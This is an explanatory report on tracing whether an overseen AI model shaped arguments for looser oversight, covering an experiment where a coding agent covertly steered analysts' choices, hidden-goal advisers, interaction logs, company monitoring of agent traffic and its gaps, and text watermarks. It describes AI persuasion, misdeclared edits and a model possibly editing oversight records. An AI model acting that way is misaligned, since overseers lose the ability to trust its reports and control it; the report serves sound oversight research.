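Fifty analysts experienced in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Their job was to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and to recommend whether to extend or discontinue it. On the way they had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options:

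- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms;
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme;
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its side without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

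The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four choices of method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report on the trial, gives rates ranging from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for the measure of yield. Each option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Random assignment reveals the agent's influence across the group, but not in any one analyst's choices.

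KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, says that analysts who had already stated a choice switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

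The effect on the final recommendation was weaker and less certain. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the agent's preference shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, points out that an analysis without adjustments gave a p-value of 0.037, and that both figures come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values.

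The effect may have been weaker partly because the analysts had a numerical estimate by this stage and a threshold to compare it with. But the agent had already influenced how they calculated the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four choices of method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A manager who worried only about whether a model had recommended looser review would miss that the model could also affect the memo's conclusion by suggesting how to count harmful changes.

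Afterwards, the analysts accurately recalled most of their decisions. When they explained their reasons, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of the analysts, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced those analysts about as much as it influenced the people who gave it more of the credit.

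The 15% figure shows that people seldom volunteer that they used an agent. It doesn't show that the other analysts had forgotten the agent or would have denied using it. They were explaining why they had made their choices, and a person can give a good reason without saying where she heard it. They may also have seen no point in telling the researchers about an agent the researchers had supplied. If authors who used a model failed to mention it 85% of the time, and authors who did not use one never mentioned one, a manager who began with even odds that a model was involved would still put the chance at 46% after reading a memo that didn't mention one.

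An analyst who says a choice was her own may also be sincere, because people can fail to notice what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates properties with manipulated asking prices. The prices affected the agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as strongly as they affected the undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced by the prices, but the professionals mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement. The statistician might likewise explain at length why yield per hectare was the natural measure. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, similarly concluded from the Anthropic trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

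The trial probably overstates how far a model would sway people in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences so they could measure the effect. They used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, added that the task had fairly low stakes and little to do with values, and suggested that people are harder to influence on questions that matter to them.

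However, models can have strong preferences without such instructions. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Unlike a coin flip, an ordinary model would push most analysts in the same direction, so several colleagues who had each consulted it might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Following the agent is not a mistake either. Every option was defensible, and the agent may well have helped. Mediafax reports that three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of another 11 who had chosen to work without an agent. The 11 were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. Still, if a company tried to keep its staff's arguments independent by stopping them from using models, it might get worse arguments.

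### When persuasion is weak

A much larger experiment, published a month later, found that a chatbot trying to change people's minds had hardly any effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

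Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. In standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, about a tenfold difference. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to listen to an argument.

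This doesn't contradict the Anthropic trial, because the people in the two experiments were in different situations. The chatbot users already had an opinion on the policy and no decision to make, and the chatbot had to wait for them to raise the subject. The analysts had to choose a method within about an hour, often with no prior view, and the agent's role was to help them choose. Many probably adopted its suggestion because it was a reasonable way to finish the job.

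Secrecy alone does not explain the small effect either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about personal decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and most participants still described them as helpful. As in the Anthropic trial, people had asked for advice on a decision they were facing.

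The engineer's afternoon with the model was more like these consultations than like eight weeks of casual chat. She raised the subject of review herself and kept the model on it for hours. Unlike the analysts, she knows her field and probably started with an opinion, which should make her harder to persuade. If she had only used the model for unrelated coding during those months, and its replies had occasionally included complaints about slow reviews, Velez and colleagues' result would be more relevant and her manager would have less reason to worry.

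Given this difference, the manager would do better to ask the engineer whether she discussed review with the model than whether sampling was her idea. She may not know whose idea it was, but she probably remembers whether she spent an afternoon discussing review with the model. Her answer would establish only exposure, which isn't enough to apply the discounting rule, but the manager could use it to decide whether to look further. None of these experiments tested whether people remember consulting a model better than they remember what it contributed.

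### What disclosure rules have achieved

Academic publishers have already tried requiring authors to report AI use. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics issued guidelines that exclude AI systems from authorship and ask researchers to declare any use of them. The journal *Science* allows AI assistance with writing if authors declare it. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) notes that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, requires full disclosure and recommends putting it in the acknowledgements.

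*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements about AI use in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers in the main and Findings collections of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Neither rate resulted from strict enforcement. These rates don't measure compliance, because nobody knows how many of the remaining authors used AI without reporting it.

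To estimate compliance, researchers need a measure of AI use that doesn't depend on what authors say. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) used statistics to estimate how common AI-generated text was in 5.2 million papers from 5,114 leading journals, published between January 2021 and June 2025, and compared the results with the journals' policies. It concluded that the policies had not curbed the surge. This method can detect a trend across thousands of papers, but because it examines wording, it would miss an author who took an idea from a model and wrote it up alone.

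A disclosure statement can also include everything a policy requires and still tell readers little about how a paper's authors used AI. The same statement, about using language models to help write and polish the manuscript, appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. The researchers who found it thought it contained all the expected details, but its recurrence in unrelated papers made them suspect that some authors were disclosing to satisfy the policy rather than to inform readers. Such a statement might meet a conference's requirements, but polishing is the kind of help that matters least for a discounting rule.

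Almost half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. People surveyed for the same research considered this the least necessary detail in a disclosure. It could be the most useful detail for a discounting rule, because "we did not use the model to generate ideas" would settle the main question if it were reliable. But people in the memory experiment often got this kind of claim wrong. Even if a conference made the statement compulsory and checked that every paper included it, honest authors would still sometimes be mistaken.

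A voluntary disclosure can be more useful. In posts about his risk paper, Andrew Maynard credited Claude Fable 5 with applying his approach in a way that had not occurred to him. His disclosure covers the idea as well as the wording, which someone applying a discounting rule would need to know.

Maynard's disclosure was easier to make than the engineer's would be. An author who expects a disclosure to weaken her case has a reason to leave it out, but Maynard's paper did not argue for looser oversight, so a discounting rule gave him no such reason. He could also check his memory against Fable's written account of the work. Without such an account, an author has to rely on memory, which in the experiment failed most often when the AI supplied the idea and the person did the writing.

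Authors could rely less on memory by keeping notes. KIberblick advises people who use AI agents to write down which way they are leaning before they enter a prompt, ask for the best opposing argument, and record which alternatives the agent suggested and which they examined themselves. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the user's own view first, or present the strongest case for every option. These suggestions are meant to improve decisions, but such notes would also help trace the source of a memo. If the engineer had written "annoyed by the backlog, no proposal yet" before her conversation and "sample one in ten?" after it, she would have good evidence that the idea took shape while she was using the model. But she would need to have known beforehand that the conversation might lead to a proposal about oversight.

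## Recording interactions and searching the records

Software can record a conversation even if no one expects it to matter, and the record doesn't fade as memories do. An *interaction log* is a stored record of what people asked a model and what it answered or did. A developer's company-wide log could hold the engineer's entire conversation with the model that afternoon, including the ideas she turned down, but it wouldn't link that conversation to the memo she wrote the next morning. Other tools attach the record to a document, so a reader can start from a sentence and find the request that produced it. These tools mostly capture help that an author asks for while working on the document itself.

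### Records attached to a document

Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, describes one such tool, Reactant. It works with AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files on an author's computer. A single request goes through six steps:

1. The author types a request into the document beside the passage it concerns, such as a tag asking for a shorter paragraph, and tells the agent to carry out the requests in the file.
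2. Reactant compares the file with the last version it recorded. If the author has typed or pasted anything since then, Reactant saves the difference as an "unbound" change, meaning one with no recorded request behind it.
3. Reactant takes a snapshot of the text and gives the agent a copy to edit.
4. The agent edits the copy and submits a list of its edits: the words it added, the words it deleted, and the old wording it turned into new wording.
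5. Reactant checks the list against snapshots from before and after. The words must be where the agent said they were, and the declared edits must turn the old text into exactly the new text. If they do, Reactant stores the list with the request and both snapshots.
6. Reactant links the lists from successive requests, so a reader can follow a phrase back through its earlier wordings. Xiao calls this chain the phrase's lineage.

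Reactant relies on the agent to declare how old wording became new, and checks only that the declaration fits the snapshots of the text before and after the edit. In Xiao's example, an agent corrects "recieved" to "received" and declares that one word became the other. The snapshots would be identical if the agent had deleted the misspelling and written a new word, so comparing them can't establish which description is right.

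The difference is trivial for a spelling mistake. But suppose the engineer's draft of the review memo warned that sampling would miss rare faults, and the agent replaced the warning with a sentence about savings. If the agent declared the new sentence a rewording of hers, the lineage would trace it to her words, but the snapshots would still show the warning disappearing. The snapshots are therefore better evidence than the lineage when the agent is the overseen model.

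Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it. The introduction's history contains 62 versions: one starting text, 38 produced by requests to an agent, and 23 unbound changes. Three academics also used the tool for over four months. One of them found that a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student came from a vague instruction, which had also led the agent to alter another file. These are reports from willing colleagues, and Xiao did not formally compare Reactant with other tools.

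A discounting rule is weakest on unbound changes, because that label covers both words a writer thought of and words she copied from a chatbot in another window. The whole review memo would be unbound or starting text. If the engineer had held her discussion inside the document, which Reactant also allows, the document's history would have kept the model's suggestions even after she deleted them from the text.

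*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Humanly, an online editor that logs typing, deletions, pasting, use of a built-in AI assistant, and each time the writer leaves the page. Whoever sets the task can allow full AI assistance, limit it to chat or polishing, or turn it off. At the end, Humanly can issue a sealed certificate containing the log, a replay of the writing, and figures for how much of the text the writer typed, pasted or took from the assistant. A digital signature covers selected parts of the certificate, so a reader can tell whether those parts were later changed.

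Humanly can also estimate whether a person or a program did the typing. In a test on 17 sessions by people and 20 by an AI agent, the detector caught 85% of the agent's sessions and wrongly flagged none of the people's. But 17 sessions are too few to rule out a 10% false alarm rate, since a detector with that rate would have about a one in six chance (0.9¹⁷) of flagging none of them.

If the engineer had written her memo in Humanly with the assistant turned off, the certificate would accurately show a person typing every word, with no AI involved. A manager could easily take this to mean that the argument was hers, though a certificate mainly establishes who supplied the wording, not the idea. Zhu and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because a writer can retype or dictate text from another AI system without leaving a trace. But in their user study, people who reviewed certificates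 rated them 4.36 out of 5 on average for fairness and trustworthiness.

Logs can also contain information their owners need to keep secret. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for security research, where a transcript might reveal an unpublished vulnerability. In its demonstration, researchers write notes on papers they have read, a small Llama model groups the papers and drafts a review of them, and the researchers check every claim. The pipeline stores the model's settings, the prompts and the outputs, but the released version replaces the sensitive transcripts with hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. An auditor who later receives a transcript can recompute its hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file since it was hashed.

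Binkyte and colleagues propose giving reviewers a summary and the hashes, and giving redacted logs only to trusted auditors. This would suit a company whose staff discuss weaknesses in its code with a model. However, a matching hash does not show that the author logged every relevant conversation. In the same position paper, which includes one worked demonstration, they also suggest recording the interactions that materially influence the results and leaving out exploratory ones, but the engineer's complaints about the backlog would have looked exploratory that afternoon.

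### Searching for an argument's origin

A company-wide log avoids that choice by keeping every conversation, but someone still has to find the right one. The simplest method is to search for exact text, such as an unusual phrase or figure from the memo. This works well for text copied from the model, but badly if the author wrote the memo in her own words.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed a search that can survive rewording. They had built a program that paraphrased AI-written text well enough to defeat several detectors. As a defence, they suggested that the company running a model store everything the model writes and compare any suspect text with the whole collection. In one version, software converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computes

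score(y) = maxᵢ (y · yᵢ) / (|y| |yᵢ|),

where y stands for the suspect text and yᵢ for the i-th stored output. The score is the similarity between the suspect text and its closest match, and the company treats the text as the model's if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more heavily reworded text but also more text that people wrote independently.

The researchers tested the idea on collections of 15 million outputs, with the threshold set so that only 1% of human-written texts matched anything. The search found 97% of paraphrased passages in a collection based on books and 80% in one based on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure was 90% when the collection held a million outputs, so larger logs make the search harder. These results came from BM25, an older method that compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. It beat the comparison of meanings,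 probably because even a thorough paraphrase keeps many of the original's distinctive words. BM25 also allows a model's records to be searched without using a language model.

Later work in the same year found that five successive rounds of paraphrasing could cut the accuracy of this kind of search by 75%, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). It was unclear whether the paraphrasing had destroyed the original meaning or the search had failed to recognise it. The survey also notes that only a model's owner can run such a search, since nobody else has the outputs. This is less of an obstacle for a developer studying how its own staff use its model.

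The review memo is a harder case than any of these because it may share only one idea with the conversation, whereas a paraphrase follows its original sentence by sentence. Krishna and colleagues' search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the query was only 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and it needed about 50 tokens to work well. The idea "Review one in ten changes instead of all of them" is much shorter than 50 tokens.

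Adapting the method to arguments would also mean storing both sides of each conversation, with timestamps, rather than only the model's outputs. If the engineer proposed sampling and the model agreed, a search of the outputs alone would find the model recommending sampling and make it look as though the idea came from the model. She might also have pasted her finished memo into the model to check the grammar, which would produce a perfect match even though she had already written the memo. An investigator could split the memo into its proposal, reasons and evidence, search for each one separately, then read the matching conversations to see who raised each point first. The same conversations might also show which alternatives the model offered and the memo left out.

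Because long transcripts take time to read, Bousmah (2026), in *LLMography*, tried giving part of that work to a model. Software built on an OpenAI model scored 19 engineering students' conversations with AI systems and gave them an average of 87 out of 100 for human direction. Nobody can say how accurate such scores are without an independent measure of who directed the work. A company would also have to avoid letting the overseen model score its own conversations.

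### A million conversations

The larger the log, the more matches a search will find by accident. Suppose a company has logged a million conversations, and a search for the memo's argument matches an unrelated conversation once in every 100,000. The search will turn up about ten accidental matches. In Krishna and colleagues' test, 1% of human texts matched something among 15 million outputs, which is roughly one false match per 1.5 billion comparisons. The rate assumed here is much higher because an investigator looking for a shared idea would have to accept looser matches than someone looking for a reworded passage.

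If the engineer has had 300 conversations with the model, searching only those cuts the expected number of accidental matches to 0.003. But that search would miss the idea if a colleague heard it from the model and passed it on to her. An investigator could compromise by, for example, searching the conversations of her 20-person team.

| Conversations searched | Expected accidental matches | Exposure the search would miss |
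|---|---|---|
| The engineer's 300 | 0.003 | Anything that reached her through colleagues |
| Her team's 6,000 | 0.06 | Anything from other teams |
| The company's 1,000,000 | 10 | Anything that nobody logged |

Suppose the search finds the true source 80% of the time when it is among the conversations searched, and the manager starts with even odds that the idea came up in the engineer's own conversations with the model. A match among those 300 conversations has a likelihood ratio of about 267 (0.8 / 0.003) and raises her estimate to more than 99%. A company-wide search would almost certainly find a match even if the model had nothing to do with the memo, so finding one is almost no evidence that the model was involved. Someone would have to read the ten or so matching conversations and work out whether the idea could have reached the engineer from any of them.

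The figure of 267 is too high for someone whose job involves code review. She talks about review more than most staff, so her conversations will match a memo about it more often by chance. If one in 1,000 of them matched by chance, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 3.3 and the manager's estimate to 77%. The same problem arises when a proposal is obvious, because many people will have discussed it with the model for unrelated reasons.

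Even a true match shows only that the idea came up. If the engineer asked in her first message how to cut the backlog and the model suggested sampling, the model probably supplied the idea, but she may already have had it in mind.

### How much companies record

Companies that build AI systems already monitor some internal use, but they do it to find agents that break rules or evade restrictions, not to trace arguments. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, an article on research from Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that a model reviews each session about half an hour later. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor has access to the full conversation, including the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and the unmonitored traffic comes mainly from custom or local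 setups.

That figure applied to coding traffic, and coverage of other work may differ. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported gaps in the system as it stood in July. They estimated that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI then described an expanded system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on that description, says the expanded system covers all internal traffic from OpenAI's programming agent Codex and most work by models above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

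These figures show how much activity a monitor reviews, but tracing an argument depends on how long the company keeps the conversations and whether anyone can search them. The engineer's afternoon conversation might not count as coding traffic if she used an ordinary chat window. If a monitor did review it, it would find nothing to flag in a polite discussion of sampling, and IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's staff see only the interactions that look problematic. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week. The conversation could remain in the log without anyone connecting it to the memo.

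A delay before review matters less for tracing an argument than for stopping an agent. Help Net Security points out that a warning may arrive after a company has merged an agent's code. An investigator tracing a memo's argument weeks later needs only the stored conversation.

The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also describe a form of influence that conversation logs would not capture. Code, tests and documentation written by agents build up in a company's files, and people come to judge what is normal by them. An engineer could pick up a relaxed view of the model's mistakes from a document the model wrote months earlier, without discussing the subject with it. A document-level record could reveal this exposure if someone had kept one for the older document.

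### Gaps in the record and who controls it

A company's logs will always miss some of the model's influence. The engineer might use the model at home through a personal account. If her employer developed the model, it may still have that conversation in its customer records, but its privacy promises may forbid searching them. A colleague might also repeat the model's idea to her over lunch. The logs would include the colleague's conversation with the model, but no record that the colleague had passed the idea on to her.

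Deleting old logs creates another gap. If a company keeps conversations for 90 days and considers the memo after four months, the log of that afternoon's conversations is gone. Limited storage is unlikely to be the main reason for deletion. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing everything ChatGPT wrote would take only 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. Usage has grown greatly since then, but one company's staff account for a small part of it. Privacy is a better reason to delete logs, since people tell a model about their health, their colleagues and their half-formed ideas.

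Searching the engineer's conversations because she proposed less oversight would also look like an investigation of her. People who expected such searches might take sensitive questions to a personal account, where the company couldn't trace the model's influence. In the Humanly study, some writers were uneasy about detailed recording even of ordinary writing tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend telling people what the software logs, who can inspect the logs and how long they are kept. A company could also let the engineer run the search first, or have someone outside her management chain run it and pass on only the relevant passages. But Krishna and colleagues warn that even a search tool that answers only yes or no could expose private text, and a manager could use one to test guesses about what staff had been discussing.

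Binkyte and colleagues warn that someone could alter records afterwards to misrepresent how an author used AI. Hashing each conversation when it ends and storing the hash elsewhere would expose later changes, but not a conversation that the software never recorded. Neither the person arguing for looser oversight nor the overseen model should be able to edit the records. Preventing the model from editing them may be difficult if it helps maintain the company's software, as Claude Opus 4.6 did at Anthropic.

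Responsibility for the log may be unclear as well. Help Net Security reports that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found several safety responsibilities at AI companies for which no one is publicly named, including the power to pause or restrict a model. The researchers suggest publishing summary figures and giving the full operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. Such an auditor could also search for the origin of an argument without giving the company's managers access to staff conversations.

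Finding no matching record is weaker evidence when the log would have missed more of the true cases. With the same invented figures as before, finding no match among the engineer's 300 conversations would lower the manager's estimate that the idea had come up in them from 50% to about 17%. But she might instead ask whether the idea reached the engineer from the model by any route. If half of such influence travels outside the log, through personal accounts, colleagues or speech, the search would find only 40% of true cases, and an empty result would lower her estimate from 50% to about 38%. If the company had deleted the records from the relevant months, an empty result would leave her estimate at 50%.

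## Watermarks and AI-text detectors

Even if a company has deleted the engineer's conversations, it can still use software to check her memo for signs of AI writing. Some programs look for a *watermark*, a statistical pattern placed in a model's word choices so that software can later recognise its text. Others look for features that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. Both examine wording, so they work best on model-written text that the author has edited little.

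### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to put a pattern into these draws:

1. The software computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator. The same token always gives the same start, so anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can repeat this step later.
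2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list containing the rest.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities.
4. To check a text later, a detector rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many tokens are on their lists. It doesn't need the model or any stored record of what the model wrote.

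Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If green tokens had half the probability before, they now have 88%. But if the model was 99% sure of one red token, it will still choose that token about 93% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices where several tokens were likely. It has little effect on a line of standard code, or on the word after "Barack", which is almost certainly "Obama".

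A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. An unmarked text is expected to contain γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds that. A detector that flags texts with z above 4 will wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000.

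Suppose a model writes 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, and 140 of them are green. The count expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 5.7 and the detector flags the text. Real watermarks can be stronger. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with the small model OPT-1.3B, an average of 159.5 tokens were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised.

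### What ordinary editing does to the signal

Now suppose someone rewrites the 200 tokens in the course of ordinary work, and a quarter of the model's tokens keep their signal. Those 50 tokens are still green 70% of the time, while the other 150 are green only half the time, by chance. The expected count is 35 + 75 = 110, and z falls to 1.4, which is unremarkable. A longer text can make up for the dilution:

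| Text | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 140 | 5.7 |
| 200 tokens, a quarter of the signal left | 110 | 1.4 |
| 800 tokens, a quarter left | 440 | 2.8 |
| 1,600 tokens, a quarter left | 880 | 4.0 |

Even at 1,600 tokens, the detector would catch only about half of such texts, because their average score would be 4, the detection threshold, and about half would fall below it by chance.

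After editing, a token keeps its signal only if the tokens that determined its green list are also unchanged. In the 2023 method, one previous token determines the list, so changing a quarter of the words at random would leave about 56% of the signal (0.75²). If four previous tokens determined it, the same editing would leave about 24% (0.75⁵). Writers often rewrite one paragraph and leave the next alone, which preserves more of the signal than random edits would.

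The first measurements were fairly encouraging. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) could detect a watermark after strong paraphrasing by people, using 800 tokens on average at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrasers tend to keep fragments of the original, and the evidence from these fragments accumulates over a longer text. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) tested a different watermark at a higher false alarm rate of 1%. They could reliably detect it in 35 tokens from two models, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. A third model, Alpaca-7B, gave more predictable answers, and they could detect the watermark in only about a quarter of its responses, which had a median length of around 100 tokens.

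These results are three years old and come from small models. Companies now watermark text from much larger models, but there appear to be no comparable public figures for how well those watermarks survive human rewriting. There also seem to be no measurements for summarising, where the watermark's presence should depend on who writes the summary. When a model summarises a human report, it generates every word, so the summary carries a watermark even if all the facts came from people. A person who summarises a model's report keeps its facts but few of its word sequences, which probably removes the watermark.

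### SynthID-Text and Claude

Google DeepMind published a watermark called SynthID-Text in 2024 and tested it on its Gemini models. Claude now uses a version of it, described in Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). SynthID-Text runs a tournament between candidate words that the model might have used anyway. A secret key and the preceding words determine which candidate wins, and someone with the key can later check whether a text contains unusually many likely winners. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, where the moves look random but anyone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards.

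According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Because the watermark has no visible effect, it is practical to use, but the engineer's colleagues couldn't spot it by reading.

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for its recent models and many older ones, across its chat, programming and developer products. On some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer has changed the randomness settings. The detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, news organisations and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need it to comply with the law.

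Even a correct positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Anthropic says the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrected the grammar, it may have made too few changes to detect. The watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation, so an investigator couldn't use it to find the original chat in a log. It also cannot identify text from another company's model, which would have a different key or none.

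Outsiders can't easily check for a watermark without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested Claude Fable 5.1 by asking it to copy out a sentence containing a number and then pick one of four words. If the preceding text affects the random draw, the number should shift the choice consistently. A published test found no such effect in ten configurations. In a redesigned test, the probability of the favoured word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were not then listed as watermarked.

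Desyatirikov still counted the planned test as inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more than others. An open model without a watermark had also produced a shift of about the same size. But after Anthropic began watermarking the two comparison models, one of them began to show a similar shift without any refusals, which favours the watermark as the explanation. A developer investigating its own model has the watermark key and does not need such indirect tests, but an outside auditor would need access to the developer's detector.

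### What the law requires

Companies added these watermarks largely because of European law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December it has also covered systems already on the market before August. Providers that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

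A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) and make their detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code lists watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable methods and restricts it to specialists.

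The marking requirement in Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers much of the AI writing help that would matter for a rule that discounts arguments from the overseen model. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) require marks on summaries and on rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. They exempt grammar correction, minor polishing and source code, including comments that form an integral part of the code.

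Two other exemptions matter more for arguments about oversight. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service, so an unreleased model may produce unmarked text while its developers are debating how closely to watch it. The guidelines also exempt some business applications if their output is strictly technical, goes only to a limited group of professionals and stays inside the company. A memo arguing for less review probably isn't strictly technical, but a model's analysis of past code changes might be.

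None of this requires the engineer to disclose that she consulted a model. Article 50(2) applies to providers, and a separate duty to label AI text covers some writing published to inform the public, but not internal memos. The Commission also says providers need not keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. A company could therefore comply fully and still have no record of who first suggested sampling.

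### Detectors that don't need a watermark

Other detectors look for statistical differences between human and AI writing. Several early ones relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. AI writing tends to have low perplexity because models usually generate likely words. But people also write predictable prose, especially in technical documents or in a second language.

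*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the writing look more human to the detectors. A later group built detectors for essays from one standardised test and reported near-perfect results, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. Neither result necessarily applies to current systems or to engineering memos, but together they show that accuracy can depend heavily on whether a detector suits the writing it examines.

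Even an accurate detector can mislead if AI text is rare. Schnell imagines one that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 19. If half the texts come from AI, a flagged text has a 95% chance of being AI-written. If only 1% do, the chance is about 16%, because there are so many more human texts to flag by mistake.

Schnell also describes a limit that no detector can beat. Imagine a perfect detector that knows the exact probability P_H(x) that a person would write any text x, and the probability P_A(x) that a model would. The total variation distance between the two sources is

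TV(P_H, P_A) = ½ Σₓ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|.

It is 0 if people and models write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. When the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible average error is

½ (1 − TV(P_H, P_A)).

If the distance between the model's writing and human writing is 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. If the distance is 0, the detector can only guess. A better algorithm can get closer to this limit but not past it. A watermark changes the limit by moving the model's writing further from human writing.

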